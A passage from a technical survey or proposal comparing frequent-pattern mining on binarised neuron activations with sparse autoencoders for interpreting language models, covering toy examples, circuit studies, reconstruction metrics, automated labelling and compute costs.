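The activation is the sum of the features that are present, and √3/2 is about 0.87. ReLU neurons can't have negative values, but gated neurons can.

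| Features present | Activation | On/off code, cut at zero | Score along f₃ | Coordinate 2 below −½? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 0 | −½ | no |
| 2 | (−½, 0.87) | 0 1 | −½ | no |
| 3 | (−½, −0.87) | 0 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | (½, 0.87) | 1 1 | −1 | no |
| 1 and 3 | (½, −0.87) | 1 0 | ½ | yes |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | 0 0 | ½ | no |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 0 | 0 | no |

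With both thresholds at zero, "feature 1" and "features 1 and 3" have the same code, and feature 3 alone has the same code as no feature at all. No pattern that a miner could find in this table tracks feature 3. If each feature is independently present at 1% of tokens, feature 3 is present in at most 1.01% of the rows that match any pattern, even if the pattern requires some neurons to be off.

A linear detector can separate the two cases. It multiplies the activation by f₃, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results:

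f₃ · f₁ = −½

f₃ · (f₁ + f₃) = −½ + 1 = +½

With a cut-off of ¼, the detector is right in every row of the table except the last. When all three features are present, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as when none are present, so no method that uses only these two numbers can distinguish the two cases.

Adding a second threshold on coordinate 2, with a column that is on when the coordinate is below −½, also separates "feature 1" from "features 1 and 3". If each feature is present at 1% of tokens, this column catches 99% of the tokens with feature 3 and has no false positives. It misses the tokens where features 2 and 3 occur together. Another column, for coordinate 1 below −¾, would catch those, but the analyst would then have two patterns for feature 3 and would need to notice that they belong together.

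Adding more thresholds can't combine these into a single pattern for feature 3. A pattern is a conjunction of limits on individual coordinates, so it describes a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Any such rectangle that contains the activations for "3", "1 and 3" and "2 and 3" also contains (0, 0), the activation when no feature is present.

Extra columns also make the search longer. Giving each of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 Small layer a second column doubles the width of the table, but it multiplies the number of candidate patterns of s neurons by 2ˢ, because a pattern can use either column for each neuron. The number of candidate four-neuron patterns rises from 3.7 trillion to about 59 trillion. Columns for extreme values also contain fewer 1s, so patterns that use them are more likely to fall below the minimum support.

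### Features that shift many neurons slightly

Mining has more trouble with a feature that shifts many neurons by a small amount. Suppose a feature raises the activations of 100 neurons by half a standard deviation each. Apart from this shift, the activations are independent and normally distributed, and each neuron counts as on when its activation passes a threshold set so that the neuron is on for 5% of tokens without the feature. When the feature is present, each neuron is on for 12.6% of tokens.

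| Detector | Fires on tokens with the feature | Fires on other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Three particular neurons all on | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| At least 9 of the 100 neurons on | about 90% | 6% |
| Sum of the 100 activations above a cut-off | 99.4% | 0.6% |

The three-neuron pattern is 16 times as common when the feature is present, so a miner may well return it, but it occurs on only one in 500 of the feature's tokens. Counting how many neurons are on works far better, even though it uses the same ones and zeros. So most of the loss in this example comes from requiring every neuron in the pattern to be on, and less from thresholding. ExplaiNN and BinaPs allow "at least *k*" conditions, but neither searches exhaustively. Real neurons are not independent, which would make both the count and the sum less reliable than they are here.

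A pattern can also pick out the tokens where a neuron's activation lies between two values, by using two thresholds on that neuron. A single ReLU latent can't do this, because it is on everywhere on one side of a flat boundary.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues' experiments on subject–verb agreement are evidence against the idea that features typically shift hundreds of neurons slightly, at least for one kind of behaviour. If features did work that way, a small set of neurons should have little control over what the model does. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that stop just before a verb, such as "The athlete that the managers", and measured how strongly it favoured "like" over "likes". The sentences followed four templates, some with a relative clause or a prepositional phrase near the verb. For each template, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to select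 a circuit (the part of the model responsible for the behaviour) and 40 more to test it.

They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences of a pair by the gradient of the model's preference with respect to that activation. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and replaced everything outside it with average activations. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's original preference that remains after this replacement, so 1 is ideal. They also replaced the circuit with averages and called the share that remained "completeness", for which 0 is ideal. This measure has little to do with either sense of "completeness" used here.

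Many earlier studies had concluded that neurons were a poor basis for circuits. Arora and colleagues think this is partly because those studies used the MLP's output, where the last weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. With the usual way of computing gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. The researchers removed this difference with RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number when computing the gradient. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons then gave nearly ideal scores on both tests.

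The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. The comparison favored the SAEs in one respect, because their circuits could include the SAE's reconstruction error, an unexplained remainder that neuron circuits don't have. Neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did in Gemma 2 2B, and substantially smaller ones in Gemma 2 9B. In both models, neurons performed similarly to SAEs. For the 2B model, increasing the SAE from 16,000 to 65,000 latents made little difference to circuit size.

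Arora and colleagues also examined how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons for this question. They read automatically written descriptions of these neurons, picked out 23, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions they tried.

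Thirteen of the 23 neurons, including the "say a capital" neuron, have a minus sign in the list, which apparently marks negative activations. A table that records only values above a positive threshold would show these neurons as off when they matter. This is another reason to give every gated neuron one column for positive values and another for negative ones.

These results show that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but subject–verb agreement in four templates is a narrow test. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group them. Mining could help, for example by finding which of the 257 neurons tend to be on together across many questions about capitals.

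### Groups of neurons from matrix factorisation

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva arrange the activations in a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z describes a feature as a weighted group of neurons. Each entry of Y gives a feature's strength at a token and can't be negative, and an analyst can use Y to see which tokens a feature is strongest on. The algorithm updates Z and Y in turn to reduce the squared error. After each update, it keeps only the largest 1% of weights in each column of Z, which leaves about 143 neurons per feature in Llama 3.1 8B.

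The researchers had GPT-4o mini describe each feature and write five sentences matching the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to the matching sentences. Public SAEs trained on MLP outputs did about as well, while small SAEs that the researchers trained on the same data with the same number of latents did worse.

The researchers then tested steering, which means strengthening a feature while the model writes and checking whether the text moves towards the feature's concept. For each feature, the model continued the words "I think that" eight times at each of seven strengths in both directions. GPT-4o mini rated the 112 continuations for concept and fluency on scales from 0 to 2, and the researchers kept the best combination of strength and direction for each feature. The neuron groups scored higher than the SAEs in every layer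 tested of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The groups also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral text from the average on text about the concept. The paper used GPT-2 in other experiments, but not in this comparison with SAEs.

The absolute scores are low. Across five layers of Llama, the average combined score for concept and fluency ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23. The comparison with the public SAEs was also uneven, because it used all 100 features from a small factorisation but 100 random latents from very large dictionaries. The factorisation probably captured broader concepts, which may be easier to steer towards. The small SAEs avoid this mismatch, but the researchers report that they were unstable to train with so few latents and so little data. The researchers did not test factorisations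 with 500 or more features, so the method's coverage of a whole layer is unknown.

A further experiment on the days of the week is especially relevant to mining. After the factorisation, the researchers marked the strongest neurons in each feature with a 1 and the rest with a 0, then counted the strongest neurons that features shared. The features for the seven days shared many. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared neurons raised the logits (the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities) of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised the logit of that day's name by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others.

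A lattice of closed patterns would represent such a structure naturally. The shared neurons would form a general pattern that occurs at every day name, with seven longer patterns below it, each adding one day's own neurons. However, Shafran and colleagues binarised the weights of features they had already found from graded activations, so their result doesn't show whether a miner would recover the same groups from binarised activations.

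### Coalitions of neurons

Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2026), in *Hedonic Neurons*, looked for groups of neurons that have more effect together than separately. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B to score how well a document matches a search query, and analysed the MLP neurons in layers 7 to 14.

The researchers first assigned a value to every pair of neurons in a layer, in one of two ways. The simpler value is the correlation between the two neurons' activations, reduced if their output weights point in similar or opposite directions. The other measures whether removing both neurons changes the layer's score by more than the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. They approximated it with a second derivative multiplied by the average product of the two activations. They then used an algorithm from game theory that treats each neuron as a player whose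 payoff is its average value with its three best partners in its group. The algorithm divides the layer so that few alternative groups would give all their members a higher payoff.

To test a group, they reset its neurons to their weights from before fine-tuning and measured how much worse the model ranked new documents. They also checked how well the group's average activation matched standard search statistics, such as how many of the query's words appear in the document. The results for the task of ranking documents by relevance, across the three models, were:

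| How neurons are grouped | Drop in ranking quality after resetting one group | Best match with a search statistic (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Clustering by activation | 0.03–0.04 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Coalitions from correlations | 0.09–0.10 | 0.47–0.49 |
| Coalitions from joint removal | 0.14–0.17 | 0.63–0.67 |

The joint-removal coalitions have an advantage on the first test because that method selects neurons for their combined effect on the score. The correlation coalitions are the better guide to mining, because mining also works from neurons that are active together. They do well, but they also use the neurons' output weights, which are not in an activation table. The gap between the last two rows suggests that activity alone misses some of the neurons' joint effects.

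Chowdhury and colleagues' method assigns each neuron to exactly one coalition, although they acknowledge that neurons in early layers are polysemantic. Mined patterns can overlap, so one neuron can appear in several. The researchers did not train or test a sparse autoencoder.

All three studies use information that binarising activations discards. Arora and colleagues select neurons using activation changes and gradients, Shafran and colleagues factorise graded activations, and Chowdhury and colleagues use correlations or second derivatives. The studies are good evidence that small groups of neurons can be meaningful units, but they don't show that an analyst could find the same groups from on/off values alone.

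### What reconstruction error shows about SAEs

The usual measure of an SAE's error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the total squared reconstruction error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their average. Published values vary widely. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which SAEs of three sizes left up to 35% of the variance unexplained in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In a study of Gemma 2 9B that they also cite, the unexplained fraction fell as dictionaries grew, following a curve that levels off at a constant above zero. If that fit holds, some error would remain however large the dictionary became. Nobody has established where the constant comes from, but one proposal is that activations contain a dense component as well as sparse features.

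A low unexplained share can also be misleading. In some models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance because a few activations are enormous. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates this direction from the rest of the variance, which it calls content. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the unexplained share of content is approximately

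(unexplained share of all variance) / (1 − w₁)

where w₁ is the share of variance along the dominant direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of all variance but left 33.0% of the content unexplained, about 890 times the reported error. With 64 active latents, SAEs left 12 to 33% of the content unexplained across the models tested. This was still better than principal component analysis with 64 components, a standard method that finds the directions with the most variance.

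Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the SAE found the right features. In the example with three features in two coordinates, a dictionary with four latents for the directions right, left, up and down reconstructs every activation exactly, because any point is a certain distance right or left plus a certain distance up or down. But none of its latents matches feature 2 or feature 3. A dictionary with the three true directions and an ordinary ReLU encoder would have a higher error, because when two features occur together it would give each one half its proper strength. An analyst who compared only the errors would therefore choose the wrong dictionary. The sparsity penalty favours the true directions, since they need only one latent to represent a feature that occurs alone.

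Another measure asks how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. It is called loss recovered, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a recent study that reports it alongside reconstruction error. If L is the next-token loss, the usual formula is

(L with zeros − L with reconstruction) / (L with zeros − L of the original model)

"With zeros" means that zeros replace the activations. This often damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 11.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.4. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss, even though its reconstruction raises the model's perplexity by 49%.

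Errors also accumulate when reconstructions replace activations in many layers. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents in one layer also help reconstruct the MLP outputs of later layers. When these reconstructions replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts. The model was fairly small, so the figure may not apply to larger ones.

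These averages are insensitive to rare features. If a feature adds a vector of length 1 at 50 of 500,000 tokens, learning it can reduce the average squared error by at most 0.0001. Learning a feature of the same strength that is present at 1% of tokens can reduce it by 100 times as much, so an SAE with a limited number of latents will tend to learn the common one. In experiments on artificial data that Shi and colleagues review, SAEs recovered rare features less well than frequent ones. Mining has a similar bias through its minimum support, but the analyst sets that limit and knows which patterns fall below it. An SAE has no explicit limit, and absorption can also keep a latent off at some tokens where its feature is present.

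### Exemplar Partitioning

If the aim is to detect concepts, it may not be necessary to reconstruct activations at all. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divides activation space into regions without training a dictionary. The method goes through the activations in order:

1. It subtracts a typical activation from each vector and scales the result to length 1.
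2. It finds the nearest exemplar, which is an earlier activation that the method has stored to represent a region.
3. If the nearest exemplar is close enough, the activation joins its region. Otherwise the activation becomes a new exemplar.
4. The method stops when a whole batch, typically 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplars.

The analyst controls how fine the regions are with a single distance threshold. The number of regions then depends on the data.

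Rumbelow tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 2B. Rumbelow used labelled texts to choose the region that best detected each concept, then measured how well that region separated new texts with the concept from texts without it. The score is the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Score |
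|---|---|
| Linear classifier trained on labelled activations | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Word-count classifier trained on labelled texts | 0.931 |
| SAE, best latent for each concept | 0.911 |
| SAE, latent that supplied the concept's description | 0.755 |

AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of SAE latents, which might have favored the SAE. Building the regions took about a thousandth as many tokens as training the SAE. However, 0.937 is the best result from five distance thresholds, the lowest of which scored 0.889. It was also obtained by representing each region by the average of its members, and using the exemplars instead lowered the score to 0.832. Counting words scored 0.931, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a method can find subtle features.

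Exemplar Partitioning has no minimum support, so a single activation can start a new region if it is far enough from every existing exemplar. This could help with rare concepts if they occur before the method stops. Rumbelow also applied the method to 21 models trained to conceal a secret word. In 19 of them, it found regions that the original model lacked and whose associated tokens were related to the secret. Rumbelow already knew the words when inspecting the regions, so this doesn't show how often someone could guess them.

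The main limitation is that the method assigns each token to only one region. In the example with three features, the six nonzero activations point in directions spaced 60 degrees apart. With a fine enough threshold, the method would create a separate region for each one. Feature 3 would be divided among the regions for "3", "1 and 3" and "2 and 3", and the partition would not show that these regions share a feature. With a coarser threshold, a token would join the region of whichever feature dominates its activation, and the method could miss a weaker feature at the same token. Linear classifiers that used the regions reached at most 90.5% of the accuracy of classifiers that used the full activations.

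The regions also depend on the order of the data, because the first activation to arrive in an unoccupied area becomes its exemplar. Rumbelow found that large regions whose members point in similar directions were the most reproducible. When the data arrived in a different order, the top fifth of regions on these properties had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their closest counterparts, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the bottom fifth. The small regions that a rare concept would produce are therefore among the least likely to reappear in the same form.

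## How readable the results are

A rule such as "neurons 12, 40 and 77 are on" is easier to state than an SAE latent's weights, but it doesn't show what the pattern means. Someone still has to read the tokens it covers and work out what they share, for example that most are names of months. The same is true of a latent, so mined patterns aren't necessarily easier to name. Most of the published evidence on naming comes from SAEs and single neurons.

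### How a language model writes and tests labels

Nobody can read the examples for thousands of latents by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released software for this in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Run the studied model over a large body of text and record where the latent is active.
2. Highlight the active tokens in some short excerpts, show the excerpts to a second language model, and ask for a short description.
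3. Give a judge, also a language model, the description and a mix of new excerpts, and ask which ones activate the latent.
4. Compare the judge's answers with the recorded activations.

This version of step 3 is called *detection*. In *fuzzing*, every excerpt has highlighted tokens, and the judge decides whether the highlights are in the right places. In *simulation*, which Cunningham and colleagues used, the judge predicts a number for every token. Simulation needs about 30 times as much input text per test.

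For a yes-or-no test on M texts, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as

(1/M) Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m]

where y_m is 1 if the latent is active in text m, ŷ_m is the judge's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree. The formula contains no magnitudes, so it applies to a pattern unchanged.

EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 latents, including $45 for scoring, which is roughly a hundred times the Llama 3.1 estimate per latent. A pruned list of patterns is affordable to label at any of these rates, but labelling the four billion chance triples in the earlier example would cost about $3.5 million even at the Llama 3.1 rate.

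### Labelling something that is only on or off

A pattern treats all the tokens it covers alike, so it has no strongest examples to put in step 2. The analyst can instead draw covered tokens at random, which may even give better labels. EleutherAI found that descriptions based only on a latent's strongest activations were too narrow, while examples from its whole range gave descriptions that also worked for weaker activations.

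The counterexamples in step 3 need more care. Suppose a pattern covers 1,000 of 500,000 tokens, 900 of them names of months, and the text contains 3,000 names of months in all. The label "names of months" would score as follows:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of covered tokens that fit the label | 0.90 |
| Share of tokens fitting the label that the pattern covers | 0.30 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of accuracy on covered and uncovered tokens) | 0.95 |
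| Jaccard overlap between pattern and label | 0.29 |

The label is much too broad, since the pattern misses 70% of the months. Balanced accuracy barely reflects this because almost all uncovered tokens are unrelated to months. A random sample of 20 uncovered tokens would include a month only 8% of the time. The analyst should therefore add harder counterexamples, such as tokens where only two of the three neurons are on, or uncovered tokens that fit the proposed label.

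In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show how a score can fail to penalize a label that is too broad. Their example has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is on only for the dogs and the cat. If the score is the share of active pictures that fit the label, "animal" and "pet" both get a perfect 1. Jaccard overlap gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. They then tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of the correct concept labels, or by adding extra ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including Jaccard overlap and F1. These two always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard overlap. Both apply directly to on/off patterns.

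### Why strong activations flatter latents

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the labels of four easily interpreted latents from Claude 3 Sonnet fitted the text that activated them. For each latent, Opus rated about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations fitted the labels very well, but weaker ones fitted less well. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions.

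If researchers judge a latent by its twenty strongest tokens and a pattern by twenty random ones, the latent gets the easier test. It would be fairer to sample from all the tokens where the latent is active, or to set a cut-off that leaves the latent on for as many tokens as the pattern. Templeton and colleagues point out that the largest activations affect the model most, so studying them is reasonable, but a score based on them reveals little about the weaker ones. These researchers also found it hard to measure how reliably a latent is active on text that fits its label.

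One can also test coherence without writing a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed a reader four excerpts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and asked for the odd one out. The four came from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. On 56 latents from a small model, the researchers were right 65% of the time overall and 78% for the strongest activations. Guessing would give 20%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents similarly, with a correlation of 0.85. The same test would work for a neuron pattern, using four tokens the pattern covers and one it doesn't. If the uncovered token came from a row where only the last neuron in the pattern was off, the test would also show whether that neuron adds any meaning.

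In another version, all five excerpts activated the latent, but one activated it much more weakly or strongly than the others. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time. If most latents marked one property as present or absent, the result should have been close to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Binarising latents before mining them may therefore merge texts that a reader would distinguish.

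### Neurons compared with latents

Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random latents with 100 random MLP neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus labelled each one and predicted its activations on new text. The latents scored significantly higher on average and also did better on the 0-to-3 scale. For 82% of the latents examined, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the latent, so someone looking at neurons one at a time would have missed most of the latents.

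Results from other models are mostly similar. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports label scores of 0.565 to 0.667 for neurons in ordinary models, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.866 for neurons in a model designed to keep only a few of them active. Shabalin and Piotrowski's result is more favourable to neurons, which they found to be nearly as coherent as transcoder latents at their very highest activations. Arora and colleagues showed that small sets of neurons can control a behaviour, but that doesn't test whether people can interpret them.

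Part of the neurons' disadvantage may come from giving each one a single label. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents to draft a broad description of a neuron, split it into separate conditions, group similar ones, and revise a description for each group. It found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revising the descriptions raised their correlation with the real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in an early layer of Llama. The number of meanings depends on how finely the agents divide a description, so it is only a rough guide.

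A pattern could be easier to name than any of its neurons. If one neuron is on for text about fruit and law, and another for text about fruit and sport, the tokens where both are on should mostly concern fruit. Zhang and colleagues found that this sometimes works for pairs of SAE latents. Comparisons between latents and single neurons don't test combinations of neurons, so they may underestimate how readable mined patterns are. But a combination can also be meaningless, and nobody has measured how often either happens with a language model's neurons.

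### Clusters, decoys and the missing readers

A clustering experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests that groups of tokens can be easy to recognise without an SAE. The experiment divided residual-stream activations from layer 20 into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each one in two until there were 2,048. A language model then tried to distinguish 20 excerpts from a single cluster from a decoy set of 20 excerpts, each taken from a different other cluster. It identified the real set about 97% of the time, compared with 79% for SAE latents and 50% for guessing.

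The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidate excerpts, and the test used the 20 closest to the centre, or the top 0.01%. The SAE had 65,536 latents with only about 39 candidates each, so the 20 excerpts for each latent included many weak activations. The test is also easy for broad groups. A set of nouns stands out from a random mixture, but "nouns" is not a very informative label. Researchers mining patterns could use the same test with randomly chosen rows, as long as they also checked how specific the labels were.

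It would be better to have people read mined patterns and predict where they hold. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey descriptions of neurons, attention heads, SAE latents and circuits, but not of mined patterns, and they note that human evaluation is uncommon in this field. Balogh named the grammatical patterns in GPT-2 by reading their typical tokens, and INSIDE-GNN and DISCERN translate rules into subgraphs, but none of these descriptions appear to have been tested on independent readers.

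### High scores without learned features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the latents' fuzzing scores were about as good as those from the trained model, but the gap was wider in small models. Scores were near chance only in a control where the same word got a new random vector each time it appeared.

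In an ordinary random network, a token starts with the same vector every time it appears, so the activations still carry information about which token it is. Many of the latents found in such a network were active on just one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to label even though the network has learned nothing. In the trained models, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but the scores don't reflect that difference.

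The same thing should happen with mined patterns. Suppose ten neurons in an untrained network are each on for a random half of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, regardless of context. All ten would be on for about 49 of those tokens. Some words are far more common than others, so one of the 49 could easily account for most of the pattern's rows, and the pattern would look like a detector for that word. A good label is therefore evidence of a learned feature only if patterns from a randomised model score clearly lower.

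Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged but restricted the SAE, fixing some of its weights at random values or keeping them close to their starting values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. This small gap is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because the mildest restriction only requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature that was unrelated to the starting point. Mining has no learned directions to restrict, so the nearest equivalent test would compare the mined sets of neurons with random sets that have about the same support.

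The number of highlights in a test can also reveal the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) analysed stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents. Wrongly highlighted excerpts averaged 3.6 highlights, and correctly highlighted ones averaged 1.9. A rule that ignored the label and only counted highlights reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that judged the labels. The rule needed to know how many highlights the wrong excerpts had, but a version without that information still scored 0.902 on 500 new latents.

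Chen did not find that the judges used this clue, and removing it left one judge's scores about the same. Published rankings may therefore be right even though the absolute scores are hard to interpret. Pattern miners can avoid the problem by highlighting exactly one token in each excerpt and varying its position.

### Labels that name the wrong property

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. A latent labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Another latent, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was active on exposure in photography. Other labels fit their latents well, including those for sadness, lists and a different coffee latent that also worked in German and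 Japanese. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the results don't show how common such errors are.

A mined pattern can get a wrong label in the same way, since its label would come from the same kind of model reading similar excerpts. Counting the distinct tokens among the pattern's rows is an easy safeguard. The count would include "coffin" if the word occurred in the text. The same count is possible for a latent if it covers every token where the latent is active.

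Abstract labels are harder to check. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected latents that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the words that activate each latent most strongly. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90% of the latents became significantly more active, though some of these effects were small. In the main experiments, the effect was large for 23 to 66% of latents.

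For 248 of the remaining latents, Gemini 3 Pro wrote ordinary text to activate the latent and paraphrased reasoning to turn it off. It judged that none of them genuinely represented reasoning. The test was strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so a latent that tracked reasoning imperfectly would probably fail too. The results are good evidence against labelling these latents "reasoning", but they don't show that the latents are unrelated to reasoning.

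Subgroup discovery is just as vulnerable to mistaking typical words for reasoning. If the target is "this token comes from a reasoning text", neurons that respond to "wait" or "therefore" will score well on weighted relative accuracy. Closed-pattern mining has no target, but whoever labels its patterns can make the same mistake. With either method, the analyst can add the suspected words to unrelated text and check whether the pattern appears. If a pattern instead disappears when reasoning text is paraphrased, the result is harder to interpret, because the paraphrase may have pushed just one neuron slightly below its threshold.

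### Long patterns and "off" conditions

Every extra neuron makes a rule harder to use. If a reader can correctly predict whether each neuron is on or off 90% of the time, and errors are independent, the reader would get all the neurons right 73% of the time for a pattern of three, 59% for a pattern of five, and 35% for a pattern of ten. Labeling the whole pattern avoids this problem, but the reader then relies on the label instead of the rule, and mining loses its main advantage in readability.

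Closed patterns are particularly long, but an analyst can shorten one by removing neurons, as long as it still matches the same rows, and list the removed neurons in a note.

"Off" conditions are harder to name because the texts a pattern covers don't show what is missing. For the pattern "12 on, 40 off", the labelling model should also be given tokens where both neurons are on, and asked to describe the difference. It might then produce a label such as "names of months, except in dates". Zhang and colleagues' results for SAE latents suggest that this method would often fail, except perhaps for neurons that are usually on.

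If a gated neuron has a second column for strongly negative activations, that column needs its own label, because the texts that make the neuron strongly negative may have little in common with those that make it strongly positive.

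## Running both methods on one layer: cost, controls and scores

The proposed comparison would apply pattern mining and an SAE to the same 3,072-neuron MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. The model is small enough that one modern graphics processor could handle the SAE work in a day or two.

### Memory and computation

A table with ten million tokens and 3,072 neurons takes about 3.8 GB as bits. The same activations would take 123 GB as 32-bit numbers. To count how often every pair of neurons is on together, a program compares two columns of ten million bits for each pair:

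3,072² × 10,000,000 ≈ 9.4 × 10¹³ bit operations

Half of these comparisons are unnecessary, because A with B is the same pair as B with A. A processor compares at least 64 bits at a time, so the count should take minutes on a single core. Counting all triples would take about a thousand times as long, and counting all sets of four would take several hundred times longer than that.

A miner avoids most of that work by abandoning rare patterns, so the work left depends on the minimum support and on how long the frequent patterns get. A small increase in the minimum support can remove most of the patterns. In the earlier example of independent neurons that are each on for 5% of tokens, a given triple would hold in about 1,250 of the ten million rows, give or take 35. Nearly all 4.8 billion triples therefore qualify at a minimum support of 1,000, but almost none qualify at 1,500, which leaves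 the 4.7 million pairs and the single neurons. Real neurons are not independent, so nobody can predict the minimum support at which this drop will occur.

The cost of an SAE follows from its size. With 24,576 latents, eight per neuron, the encoder and decoder together have

2 × 3,072 × 24,576 ≈ 151 million weights

Training takes about six floating-point operations per weight per token, two to compute the output and four to compute the corrections. The total for 500 million tokens is about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations and does not depend on what the text contains.

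| | Mining | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 million | 500 million |
| Activation data held at once | 3.8 GB table | 3.1 GB buffer |
| Weights | none | 151 million (0.6 GB) |
| Predictable work | 9.4 × 10¹³ bit operations for all pairs | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations |
| Work that depends on the data | All longer patterns | Almost none |

The autoencoder is trained from a buffer because storing all 500 million activation vectors would take 6 TB. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, kept 250,000 vectors in memory, drew training examples from them at random, and refilled the buffer when it was half empty. Running GPT-2 over the 500 million tokens adds at most 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The miner needs a fiftieth as many GPT-2 operations because it uses only ten million tokens.

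The number of tokens an SAE needs is less predictable. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found that for GPT-2 Small the number of tokens to convergence grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6. Doubling the number of latents therefore takes about 1.5 times as many tokens and twice the computation per token, or about three times the computation in total. Convergence took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens in one set of their runs, so 500 million is a modest number. It may still be enough, since Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 16,000 latents reached most of their final score on many tests within 50 million tokens.

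### Reported running times

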